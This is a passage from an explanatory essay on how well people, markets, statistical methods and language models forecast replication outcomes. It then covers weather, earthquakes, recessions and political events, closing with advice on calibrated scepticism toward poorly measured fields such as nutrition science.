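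A successful replication doesn't prove the original finding right either. If the same confounder affects both studies, both will find the same misleading association, as many of the beta-carotene studies may have done.

### Markets and discussion groups

Two SCORE teams asked people to predict which claims would replicate. One, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) explains how such markets worked in four earlier projects. Each participant received tokens and could trade contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A trader who thinks a finding has a 60% chance of replicating will buy its contract at 0.40, because she expects to gain 0.20 tokens. Her purchase pushes the price up, and traders who disagree push it back down. The final price serves as the group's estimate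 of the probability of replication.

The other team, repliCATS, asked participants to judge a claim, discuss it in a group and then judge it again. The team used 38 mathematical methods to combine their answers (*repliCATS-SCORE*).

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches by their AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

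Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 to three claims that replicate, and 0.5 and 0.3 to two that fail. We can pair a success with a failure in six ways, and she ranks five of the pairs correctly, so her AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC measures how well she separates claims that replicate from claims that fail. It doesn't measure calibration, so halving all her probabilities would leave it unchanged.

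The markets and the groups both had a median AUC of 0.76. If we count any probability above 50% as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. People evidently have some ability to predict which findings will hold up, but these figures come from only 37 replications. If about half of the 37 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.76 is roughly 0.60 to 0.92, so we can't say which approach is better. The groups' accuracy ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the method, and the top figure is probably too high, since the best of many methods tested on 37 claims will have done well partly by luck.

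The older markets give more data and a similar result. Across 103 findings, Gordon and colleagues found that the markets were right 73% of the time. They were also too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63 when 49% of the findings replicated. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found similar optimism about classic psychology experiments, where traders expected 70% to replicate and 57% did.

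Experience seems to make little difference to how well people predict which findings will hold up. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared beginners with experienced participants in structured groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. One possible reason is that anyone who reads a paper can see much of the useful information, such as the sample size and the strength of the result.

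### Three rounds of machine forecasts

People take time to read papers, so SCORE also funded automated forecasts. In an abstract for the conference Metascience 2019, researchers reported a model with an AUC of up to 0.78, as good as prediction markets. But *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) reports that a later model of psychology papers had duplicate papers in its training data and made predictions that varied with writing style. Writing style could still be a useful indicator, but only as long as careful researchers write differently from careless ones.

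SCORE's three systems did worse and could not tell replicable claims from the rest, according to *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). One used a market of trading bots, and the others drew on features of the papers and the structure of their arguments. The teams had designed the systems to predict human experts' judgements of a claim, which are only a stand-in for whether it replicates. The systems matched the overall spread of those judgements modestly well but did not capture what distinguished good claims from bad.

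The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They trained their models on hundreds of earlier replications and estimated the probability that each new claim would replicate. The benchmark was a Brier score of 0.25, which anyone can get by giving every claim a 50% chance.

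| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that every team in the first round did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. A forecaster who knows nothing will on average do worse than that constant if she varies her answers. If half of the claims replicate and she says 70% or 30% at random, her expected score is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

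The organisers released the first round's results for training before the second round, in which all the teams beat the benchmark. The median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, according to a preprint on the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. That is still below the 0.76 that people achieved on a different set of claims.

The third round used claims about health behaviour instead of SCORE's papers. The models could still rank claims, but those they scored highest replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had become used to a higher replication rate.

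A change in the base rate, the overall share of claims that replicate, makes forecasts miscalibrated even if the models weigh the evidence correctly. Suppose that a feature, such as a very large sample, is three times as common among claims that replicate as among claims that fail. If 53% of all claims replicate, the odds that a claim will replicate are 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. For a claim with the feature, the odds triple to 3.38, a probability of 77%. If the base rate falls to 46%, the probability for a claim with the feature is only 72%. A model trained on the earlier rounds will still give 77%, so its forecast for every such claim will be too high.

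This can't be the whole explanation, because probabilities that are seven points too high add only about 0.07², or 0.005, to the Brier score. Some teams must also have been overconfident about particular claims, or unlucky. With 41 claims, a replication rate of 46% has a standard error of nearly eight points, so the underlying rate may not have changed.

In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the Center for Open Science said that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of assessing research. That may be hard to achieve. If a replication has a 45% chance of success, even someone who knows the exact size of the true effect can only forecast 45%, for an expected score of about 0.25. Larger replications would make the outcomes easier to predict.

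People and machines may predict better together. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside bots trained on 402 replications. The mixed markets did at least as well as bots alone in most fields, but not in marketing or education. With only five claims per field, any of these results could be due to chance.

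### Language models that predict new studies

Language models have done better at a related task, predicting the results of experiments they have not seen. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but not that it predicted their sizes accurately, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

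Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, also tested predictions of effect sizes. She gave newer models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked the models to predict the effects. The models had no web access, and she used only papers whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. The table shows the average squared error on 21 papers, in squared standard deviations of the outcome.

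| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect, and it was typically off by 0.053 standard deviations. Some of the remaining error comes from chance in the trials. For the results where Vivalt could subtract that chance error, the model's advantage grows to 55%. The models' 80% ranges captured about 80% of the results, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

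A few papers account for much of the total error, and 21 is a small sample. The task also differs from the replication challenge, because Vivalt asked how large an effect would be, while the challenge involved predicting whether a result would cross a threshold. But the models made their predictions without seeing any results, not even a p-value. The performance of SCORE's three systems doesn't show that machines can't predict research findings.

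### A forecast from the p-value

A much simpler method predicts replication about as well as prediction markets do. It uses only the p-value of the original result and the spread of results in its field (Vu and Faridani, 2026, *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*).

A finding with p = 0.05 has only a 50% chance of being significant again in a repeat of the study with the same number of participants, even if the original estimate was exactly right. The original result lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, the threshold for significance, and the new result is equally likely to land above or below that threshold.

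It usually isn't exactly right. Imagine a field where 90% of studies look for weak effects, one standard error in size, and 10% look for strong effects of three standard errors. Every effect in this field is real. The studies of weak effects have low power, since they get a significant result in the right direction only 17% of the time. A weak effect and a strong one are about equally likely to produce a result of exactly 1.96, because each is about one standard error away from it. Weak effects are nine times as common, so about 91% of the results at 1.96 come from weak effects that got lucky. The chance that such a result replicates is

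0.91 × 17% + 0.09 × 85% ≈ 23%

The average true effect behind these results is about 1.2 standard errors, so the published estimate of 1.96 is too large by nearly two thirds. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

Vu and Faridani do the same calculation with a realistic spread of effects. They infer the spread from a field's published results, after correcting for journals' preference for significant ones. For a given p-value, they then average the chances of replication across the true effects that could have produced it.

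| Original p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Experimental social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

A result needs a p-value of about 0.0001 or less to have an 80% chance of replicating. Crossing the usual threshold of 0.05 makes little difference, because the chance changes gradually on both sides of it.

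Publication bias doesn't affect these percentages. If journals reject most results with p = 0.20 and accept those with p = 0.05, a larger share of published results will have p = 0.05, but the mix of weak and strong effects among those results stays the same. Low power is enough to explain why so many just-significant findings don't hold up, even if nobody has hidden or manipulated results.

Vu and Faridani checked the method on 70 replications that markets had also predicted, after adjusting for the larger samples in most of the replications. With each field weighted equally, the method had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The method scored better than the markets in economics, the same in psychology and worse in social science. A gap of 0.004 on 70 studies is no evidence that the method is more accurate, but the method needs no traders or prize money.

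The markets lost mainly because traders expected too many findings to replicate. Gordon and colleagues report that average prices in the three projects were 18, 14 and 1.5 percentage points above the replication rates. Removing that excess would lower the markets' score to roughly 0.20. Traders probably do know things that can't be learned from a p-value.

*Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021), from the blog Replication Index, tested a simple rule that predicts a finding will replicate if its p-value is below a fixed cut-off. Across 41 studies, the rule was right 63% of the time with a cut-off of 0.005 and 68% with 0.00006. Such a rule is crude because it discards information about how small the p-value is. With a cut-off of 0.005, for example, it treats 0.004 and 0.0000001 alike.

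The method also shows how much a failed replication should lower confidence in a finding. Vu and Faridani call an effect "near-null" if it is so small that a replication the same size as the original study would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. In experimental economics, a result at p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near-null. A failed replication of the same size raises that only to 21%, because most such replications would fail even if the effect were real. A successful one lowers it to 2%. In experimental social science, the chance of a near-null effect is already 76% before any replication, and a failure raises it only to 82%.

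These percentages are themselves rough, since the economics figures come from 18 experiments and the social science ones from 21.

### Where replication is slow or impossible

Low power and the winner's curse affect any field that draws attention to significant results from small or noisy studies. The early prostate cancer results that led to the SELECT trial may be examples.

Vu and Faridani's method doesn't require actual replications, so they also applied it to 684 articles in leading economics journals, many of them observational. At p = 0.05, they estimated the chance of replication at 34% for randomised trials and 43% to 50% for the observational designs, which mostly have larger samples.

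This doesn't make the observational findings more likely to be true. The calculation is for a repeat of the same analysis on a new sample from the same population, with any confounding still present. If smoking made a harmless food look dangerous in one large cohort, the method would correctly predict the same result in the next.

SCORE offers some direct evidence about studies that nobody can rerun. For 66 of the 164 papers, teams tested the claim on existing data that the original researchers had not used, such as another survey. About 51% of these papers replicated, compared with 48% when teams collected new data. Testing a claim on existing data does not in itself seem to make it less likely to replicate.

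Researchers who can't run replications often pool the published studies instead. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, cite a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which pooled estimates were on average nearly three times as large as those from replications in many laboratories. Their method discounts the published results for an assumed degree of publication bias and gives a prediction interval for the next study. The discount improved forecasts for two large sets of infant experiments, but in one set the intervals still contained too few of the results. Publication bias appears to be milder in most of medicine than in research on infants, so nutrition researchers should not just divide their estimates by three.

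The base rate is the hardest thing to transfer to another field. SCORE's 49% applies to positive claims in social science journals that researchers had the resources to test again. The challenge teams' probabilities became less reliable when the teams moved to health behaviour, a neighbouring field where replications are still fairly quick. If the teams moved on to diet and mortality, collecting enough results to correct their probabilities could take decades.

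## Weather, earthquakes, recessions and politics: what feedback does to forecasters

An overconfident weather forecaster can discover her error within months. Suppose she forecasts an 80% chance of rain once every ten days, and it rains on only half of those days. After about 200 days, she will have made 20 such forecasts and will typically have seen ten wet days instead of the 16 she expected. That shortfall is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

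An economist with the same flaw who forecasts recessions in one country will need far longer. A typical country is in recession about one year in eight, so if he makes one 80% forecast for every recession, he will take about 160 years to collect 20 forecasts. A seismologist who studies a fault that produces a sizeable earthquake every 22 years will need more than four centuries.

Forecasts of recessions, earthquakes and political events are worse than forecasts of tomorrow's weather. Slow feedback may explain the difference, but the weather may also be easier to predict.

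### Calibrated forecasts of rain

In Brier's 1950 sample, it rained only half the time when forecasters gave it a chance of at least 80%. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began attaching a probability of rain to its public forecasts, so its forecasters had to commit themselves to a number every day and could check it soon afterwards. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described results from several American programmes and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. ("Reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated.)

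We would expect this if daily feedback teaches calibration, but the comparison is rough. Brier had only 85 forecasts, and by the 1970s forecasters also had satellites and much better computers.

### A day further ahead each decade

Forecasters can also predict the weather accurately further ahead than they used to. Bauer (2015) reports that forecast skill three to ten days ahead has improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005.

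Most of this progress came from models based on physics. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes and start from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each. They calculate how these will change over the next few minutes and repeat the calculation until they reach the day of the forecast. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting estimates. If it rains in 35 of 50 runs, they can put the chance of rain at about 70%.

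The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading models. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows that the typical error in the model's five-day temperature forecasts for the air about 1.5 km up has fallen by 40% since 1985. Near the ground, where people need the forecast, errors have fallen by 25% in 30 years. The typical five-day error is 2.7°C in the American Midwest but 4.7°C in Siberia, where the model sometimes misses extreme cold.

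In 2025 ECMWF began issuing forecasts from a second system, AIFS, which was trained on decades of past weather instead of calculating with physical equations. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that its errors are typically 5% to 15% lower than the physics model's. For rain, it gives half a day to a day of extra warning. The physics model improved too, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes that year's gain in skill as the largest in over a decade.

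AIFS still depends on the older methods because it starts from an estimate of the current weather that combines observations with a short physics-based forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that skips this step and learns to forecast directly from observations. The system began running in real time in November 2026.

Machine-learning models have predicted hurricane tracks especially well. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by September Google DeepMind's model had predicted the tracks of the year's Atlantic and Pacific storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning.

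The University at Albany independently tested Google's AI hurricane model on 385 tropical cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026. The model beat the US government's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days, according to *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. But it tended to underestimate how strong storms would become, and it was overconfident, with probability ranges that were too narrow. AIFS also makes storms too weak. Very strong storms are rare, so both people and models have fewer of them to learn from.

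### Why accuracy fades after about two weeks

No one can measure the atmosphere perfectly, and because it is chaotic, small errors in the starting estimate grow. Suppose that errors double every two days, and that the starting error is 1/128 of the usual difference between two random days in the same season. After 14 days the error has doubled seven times, and 2⁷ is 128, so the forecast is no better than picking a random day from past years. The useful range is

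doubling time × log₂(usual difference between days / starting error)

Errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so halving the starting error extends the forecast by only two days. To forecast 28 days ahead, meteorologists would need to make the starting error 128 times smaller.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual thunderstorms, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to them. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends forecasts by less than the one before. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from simulations that a tenfold cut in today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days, from about ten days to about 15.

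ECMWF's results fit this limit. Haiden finds that its forecasts of unusually high temperatures lose the most skill directly after the second week. Some skill remains even in the fifth week, but it has shown no clear trend since 2020. The remaining skill comes mostly from things that change slowly, such as ocean temperatures during an El Niño. Long-range climate projections avoid this limit because they concern averages, which depend on the planet's energy balance and hardly at all on today's weather.

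### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield is a tiny town on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them ranged from 12 to 32 years and averaged about 22. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey forecast that the next one would come around 1988. The Survey gave it a 95% chance of happening before 1993 and filled the area with instruments.

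The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. Its size and location were as expected, but it was more than 11 years late. The instruments recorded no clear warning signs, and the fault broke in the opposite direction from 1934 and 1966.

The forecasters were so confident because they treated the 1934 earthquake as an exception that had come about ten years early. A straight line through the other five dates predicts 1988, with a 95% prediction interval of about five years on either side. If we include 1934, the gaps between earthquakes have a standard deviation of about seven years. Because there are only five gaps, the 95% prediction interval for the next one is about 22 years on either side of the average, or from 0 to 44 years. The actual wait was 38 years, well within that range.

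Six earthquakes were too few to show whether the 1934 earthquake was an exception or evidence that the fault was irregular. One reason to set it aside was that the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are almost exactly two average gaps.

### Forecasting rates instead of single earthquakes

Seismologists usually reserve the word "prediction" for a claim that an earthquake of a given size will strike a given place within a given time. A rate forecast states how many earthquakes to expect on average. If earthquakes strike at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is

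1 − e^(−rate × time)

At an average rate of one earthquake every 22 years, Parkfield had about a 30% chance of an earthquake between the middle of 1985 and the end of 1992, compared with the Survey's 95%. The same rate gives about an 18% chance of waiting 38 years or more, so the delay was not very surprising. No earthquake came by 1993, so the 95% forecast had a Brier score of 0.90, while a 30% forecast would have scored 0.09. One outcome can't show that 30% was right, because researchers need many earthquakes to test a rate forecast.

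Earthquake forecasters can test their forecasts against more earthquakes by covering a large area and including smaller ones. In a test that ran from 2006 to 2010, research groups submitted forecasts for every small square of a grid over California, and nobody could change a forecast after the test began. The region then had 31 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more. The best forecast came from Agnès Helmstetter and colleagues, who had mapped where small earthquakes had happened and assumed that larger ones would strike in the same places.

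Other researchers then combined this forecast with its rivals, and some of the combinations fitted the earlier earthquakes significantly better. José Bayona and colleagues tested 16 of these combinations on 40 new earthquakes from 2011 to 2020, and none did significantly better than the original forecast. As with explanations of the climate slowdown, fitting past data was much easier than predicting new data. However, 40 earthquakes, many of them in clusters, are too few to reveal a small improvement.

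Seismologists therefore have some skill at forecasting where earthquakes will happen and how often. They can also forecast aftershocks, because one earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. But a large earthquake on any particular day usually remains unlikely. If the daily chance rises a hundredfold from one in 100,000, it is still only one in 1,000, and a mayor who evacuated the city each time would almost always do so unnecessarily.

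### Five recessions out of 153

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as any year in which a country's output fell, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The table shows how often the average private-sector forecast predicted a fall in output.

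| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (out of 153) | False alarms (out of 1,153) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

In April of the year before the one being forecast, private-sector economists were right about whether a recession was coming in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Someone who never forecast a recession would have been right in 1,153. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than the private sector, missing 147 of the 153 recessions and raising 14 false alarms. Even in October of the recession year, private forecasters still expected growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

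The 153 recessions are not independent, since 40 of them happened in 2009 during the global financial crisis. But economists did no better before the crisis, when they foresaw none of 70 recessions. All five successes came in 2008 or later, when some countries, such as Greece, were already in long slumps.

An economist named Brigden found that the IMF had forecast 111 downturns by the spring of the year in which they happened, fewer than a quarter of the actual number (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). An and colleagues found that it had forecast slightly over half by then. Brigden's count seems to include many small countries, such as Nauru, whose economies are hard to measure.

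These counts are a little unfair to economists. A growth forecast is a single best estimate, and someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of a recession should still forecast growth. We need economists' probabilities to tell whether they saw the danger. An American survey has collected these since 1968 by asking professional forecasters how likely output is to fall in each of the coming quarters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* finds that the average answers up to 2019 had "virtually no discrimination ability" four quarters ahead. They had almost no resolution, which means they were hardly any higher before a recession than at other times.

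Economists can still forecast other things. The St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters Outlook for 2023 and Caveats Based on Past Performance* (2023) notes that economists' projections are rarely fully correct but more informative than simple extrapolation. They struggle mainly with sudden changes of direction.

### Why economists miss recessions

An and colleagues suggest three possible explanations without settling on one: a lack of information, a lack of incentives and slowness to change one's mind.

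Forecasters have less incentive to issue a warning if a false alarm hurts their reputation more than a correct warning helps it. If the loss is three times the gain, an economist should announce a recession only when she thinks it is more than 75% likely. But fear of a false alarm wouldn't stop her from forecasting a boom, and economists miss booms too. In December of boom years, their growth forecasts for the year were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. The paper treats this as some evidence that economists lack information rather than incentives.

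Economists also tend to change their forecasts in small steps. If they cut a forecast by 1 percentage point between October and April, they typically cut it by another 0.35 points by the following October. A forecaster who used all available information immediately would not revise so predictably. However, the paper could not detect this pattern in recession years, so slow revision explains the missed recessions less well than it first seems to. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Aktuğ and Rezghi, 2025) even finds that the IMF overreacts to news, though less so to bad news.

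In 2022 many economists made the opposite mistake, expecting high interest rates to cause an American recession. That October, Bloomberg Economics put the chance of one within 12 months at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). In February 2023, 58% of 48 business economists still expected a recession that year, Rugaber reported in *Economists revise U.S. recession forecast* (2023). The economy grew instead. So fear of false alarms doesn't always keep economists quiet, though a false alarm may hurt a forecaster less when everyone else raises it too.

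Newer statistical models help a little at short range. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) compares two models that forecast three months ahead. During recessions, the better model had a Brier score of 0.222, about the same as always forecasting a 53% chance of recession. The other scored 0.513, equivalent to always forecasting about 28%. Because these scores cover only recessions, a model that always forecast a recession with certainty would get a perfect 0. The scores show that the better model gives stronger warnings during recessions, but we would also need to know how often it gives false alarms at other times.

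Better methods can't make up for a shortage of recessions to learn from. The United States has had only about a dozen since 1945, while weather models can be trained on decades of hourly data. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) looks for the level at which a warning indicator shows that a recession has begun. Past data narrow this level to a range, and the paper concludes that economists can't narrow it further without observing more recessions.

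### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and over about twenty years they made more than 82,000 forecasts. He usually asked them to divide 100% among three outcomes, such as whether a country's government spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

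The experts did no better on average than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. They were also overconfident. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. They forecast better than undergraduates but no better than well-informed people from outside their field. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat nearly all of them, and formal statistical models did better still.

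Experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Tetlock called them foxes and hedgehogs, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Even the foxes were less accurate than the statistical models.

Tetlock's results show that expertise added little on questions where informed people might disagree. He left out questions that his experts would have found too easy, such as whether France would invade Spain, so his results don't show that experts know nothing about the future.

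### Social scientists and societal change

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a large group of social scientists, tested whether researchers could predict trends in the subjects they study. Starting in May 2020, 86 teams received past data and made forecasts for each of the next 12 months. They forecast Americans' life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial and gender bias, political preferences and the mood of social media posts. Six months later, 120 teams made new or updated forecasts.

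On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical models, such as the historical average or a straight-line trend. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did somewhat better if they had studied the subject they were forecasting, used simple models and relied on past data.

The tournament began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but that is a weak defence of the social scientists' forecasts because the simple models had no information about the pandemic either. A better defence is that explaining why people become polarised is different from forecasting how polarised they will be next March. Most social scientists never make such forecasts, so they had no practice, even though some of the data come out every month.

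### Forecasts several years ahead

People can get better at shorter-range political forecasting. In a tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's team asked thousands of volunteers for probabilities on questions that mostly resolved within a year, and scored their forecasts repeatedly. The best volunteers in one year, whom the team called superforecasters, generally stayed ahead in the next, so their success was not just luck.

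Evidence about longer periods is much scarcer. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Both kinds of event are rare and slow, so long-range forecasters had a better chance with them than with most political questions.

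A tournament in 2022 brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored their three-year forecasts in 2025, it found no significant difference in accuracy. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. One such miss is weak evidence about calibration, but the superforecasters made it despite their record of success on one-year questions.

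### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying experts' mistakes, while the psychologist Gary Klein admired the quick, accurate judgements of firefighters and nurses. Yet in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that we should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer useful clues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's own confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

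They were writing about intuition, and many forecasts now come from models, but models need regular patterns and past outcomes too.

| Field | Regular patterns | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Strong for about ten days, then fading | Daily |
| Earthquakes | Good for place and average rate, poor for timing | Frequent for small earthquakes, decades apart for large ones on one fault |
| Recessions | Weak a year ahead | About one recession every eight years in a typical country |
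| Politics | Some trends continue, but sudden changes are hard to foresee | Often years late and open to dispute |

Tetlock's simple rules predicted political outcomes better than either experts or newspaper readers did, so those outcomes were partly predictable. Kahneman and Klein nevertheless called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", reasoning that if highly educated experts can't outdo newspaper readers, the problem must lie in the environment. Their own account of algorithms fits the evidence better. When clues are weak, a formula can detect them and use them consistently, while a person weighs the same facts differently from one day to the next. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which formulas beat experts in 63, roughly tied in 65 and did worse in eight.

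Comparing the four fields can't show how much feedback alone matters, because weather differs from the others in many other ways. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air, and they have satellites and weather stations to measure its current state. Seismologists can't measure the stress along a fault several kilometres down. Everyone can agree on whether it rained, while economists revise their figures for years. Forecasts also don't change the weather, but they can change the economy. If a central bank believes a recession forecast and cuts interest rates, the recession may not happen, making a good forecast look wrong.

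Comparisons within weather forecasting hold most of these things constant. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are better at predicting rain and temperature than hail. Hail is rarer, so forecasters get less practice, but it also forms in small storms that are harder to predict. Forecasts for the fourth week are a more useful comparison, because ECMWF can check them as regularly as forecasts for tomorrow, with the same instruments, and they still have little skill. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people learn accurately from experience only if the task is predictable.

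Forecasters can learn calibration from feedback even when they can't learn resolution. A forecaster who checks her four-week rain forecasts will learn to stop saying 80% or 10% and to stay close to the usual frequency for the season. The Parkfield forecasters had no comparable set of past forecasts that could have shown them 95% was too high.

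## How to judge a claim from a poorly measured field

Suppose a newspaper reports that people who eat nuts every day get 20% less heart disease. One reader remembers that vitamin E failed in trials and decides that nutrition research is worthless. Another thinks there is about a 65% chance that nuts reduce heart disease at all, and a 22% chance that they reduce it by 10% or more. If a large trial found a 10% reduction, she would raise the 65% to 98%. If it found no difference, she would lower the 22% to about 1%.

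Calibrated scepticism means giving each claim a probability that matches how often similar claims have held up. A reader who practises it names the specific claim, states the probability and says what would change her mind. Rejecting all of a field's claims because some were wrong, without judging how likely each one is, is contrarian dismissal. A calibrated sceptic also applies the same standard to both sides. If she distrusts studies of meat because people misreport what they eat, she can't rely on the finding that people who reported cutting out sugar lost more weight.

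Dismissing every claim from a field amounts to forecasting that they will all fail. If 30% of nutrition claims hold up and someone gives each one a 5% chance, their Brier score (lower is better) is 0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05², or about 0.27. They would have scored 0.25 by always saying 50%, and 0.21 by always saying 30%. Someone who believed every claim and gave each a 95% chance would score 0.63.

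Dismissing a poorly measured field often starts from a good argument. It is narrower than what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls "epistemic nihilism", the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted. In *The Failure to Measure Dietary Intake Engendered a Fictional Discourse*, Archer, Lavie and Hill (2018) object that epidemiologists have collected people's memories of their diets instead of measuring what they ate, and conclude that the controversies over sugar, salt, fat and cholesterol rest on a "fictional discourse". Questionnaires are as bad as Archer and his colleagues say for many purposes, but a poor measurement still carries some information. The objection also doesn't apply to the best studies of salt, which tested urine.

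Other people distrust the institutions more than the findings. Penders (2018), in *Why public dismissal of nutrition science makes sense*, quotes the nutritionist Joan Gussow, who preferred butter to margarine because "I trust cows more than chemists". He argues that citizens who can't hold scientists to account are sensible to stop listening to them. This may explain the distrust, but it doesn't help anyone choose between butter and margarine. Many margarines used to contain trans fats, which turned out to be worse for the heart than butter. Someone who followed Gussow's reasoning was therefore right to avoid those margarines, but would still choose butter now that manufacturers have removed most of the trans fats.

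### Two tests for a whole field

Advice on when to defer to experts often assumes that their field is sound. *When should you defer to expertise?* makes this assumption explicitly. A 2011 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, gives outsiders two ways to test it.

One test is whether the field has plenty of questions that are both interesting and answerable. If it does, capable researchers have no need to produce impressive nonsense. If it has run out of them, its members are unlikely to admit this and change careers, so they will keep publishing anyway. The other test is whether people have an ideological or financial stake in the answers. The post's author thought such a stake usually did more damage than a shortage of good questions, and considered macroeconomics the clearest example of a field with both problems.

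The author thought that sound nutrition studies were almost impossible to do and junk studies were easy, so mainstream research was probably "on average pure nonsense", with a few excellent studies among the rest. Even a very extreme contrarian might be right. The author also thought that contrarians in climate science should not be dismissed out of hand, because the field had obvious ideological stakes, but wanted to read more before forming a firm opinion.

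One commenter objected that nobody can check such rules without independently knowing which fields are sound. Trials and later thermometer readings now provide a partial check.

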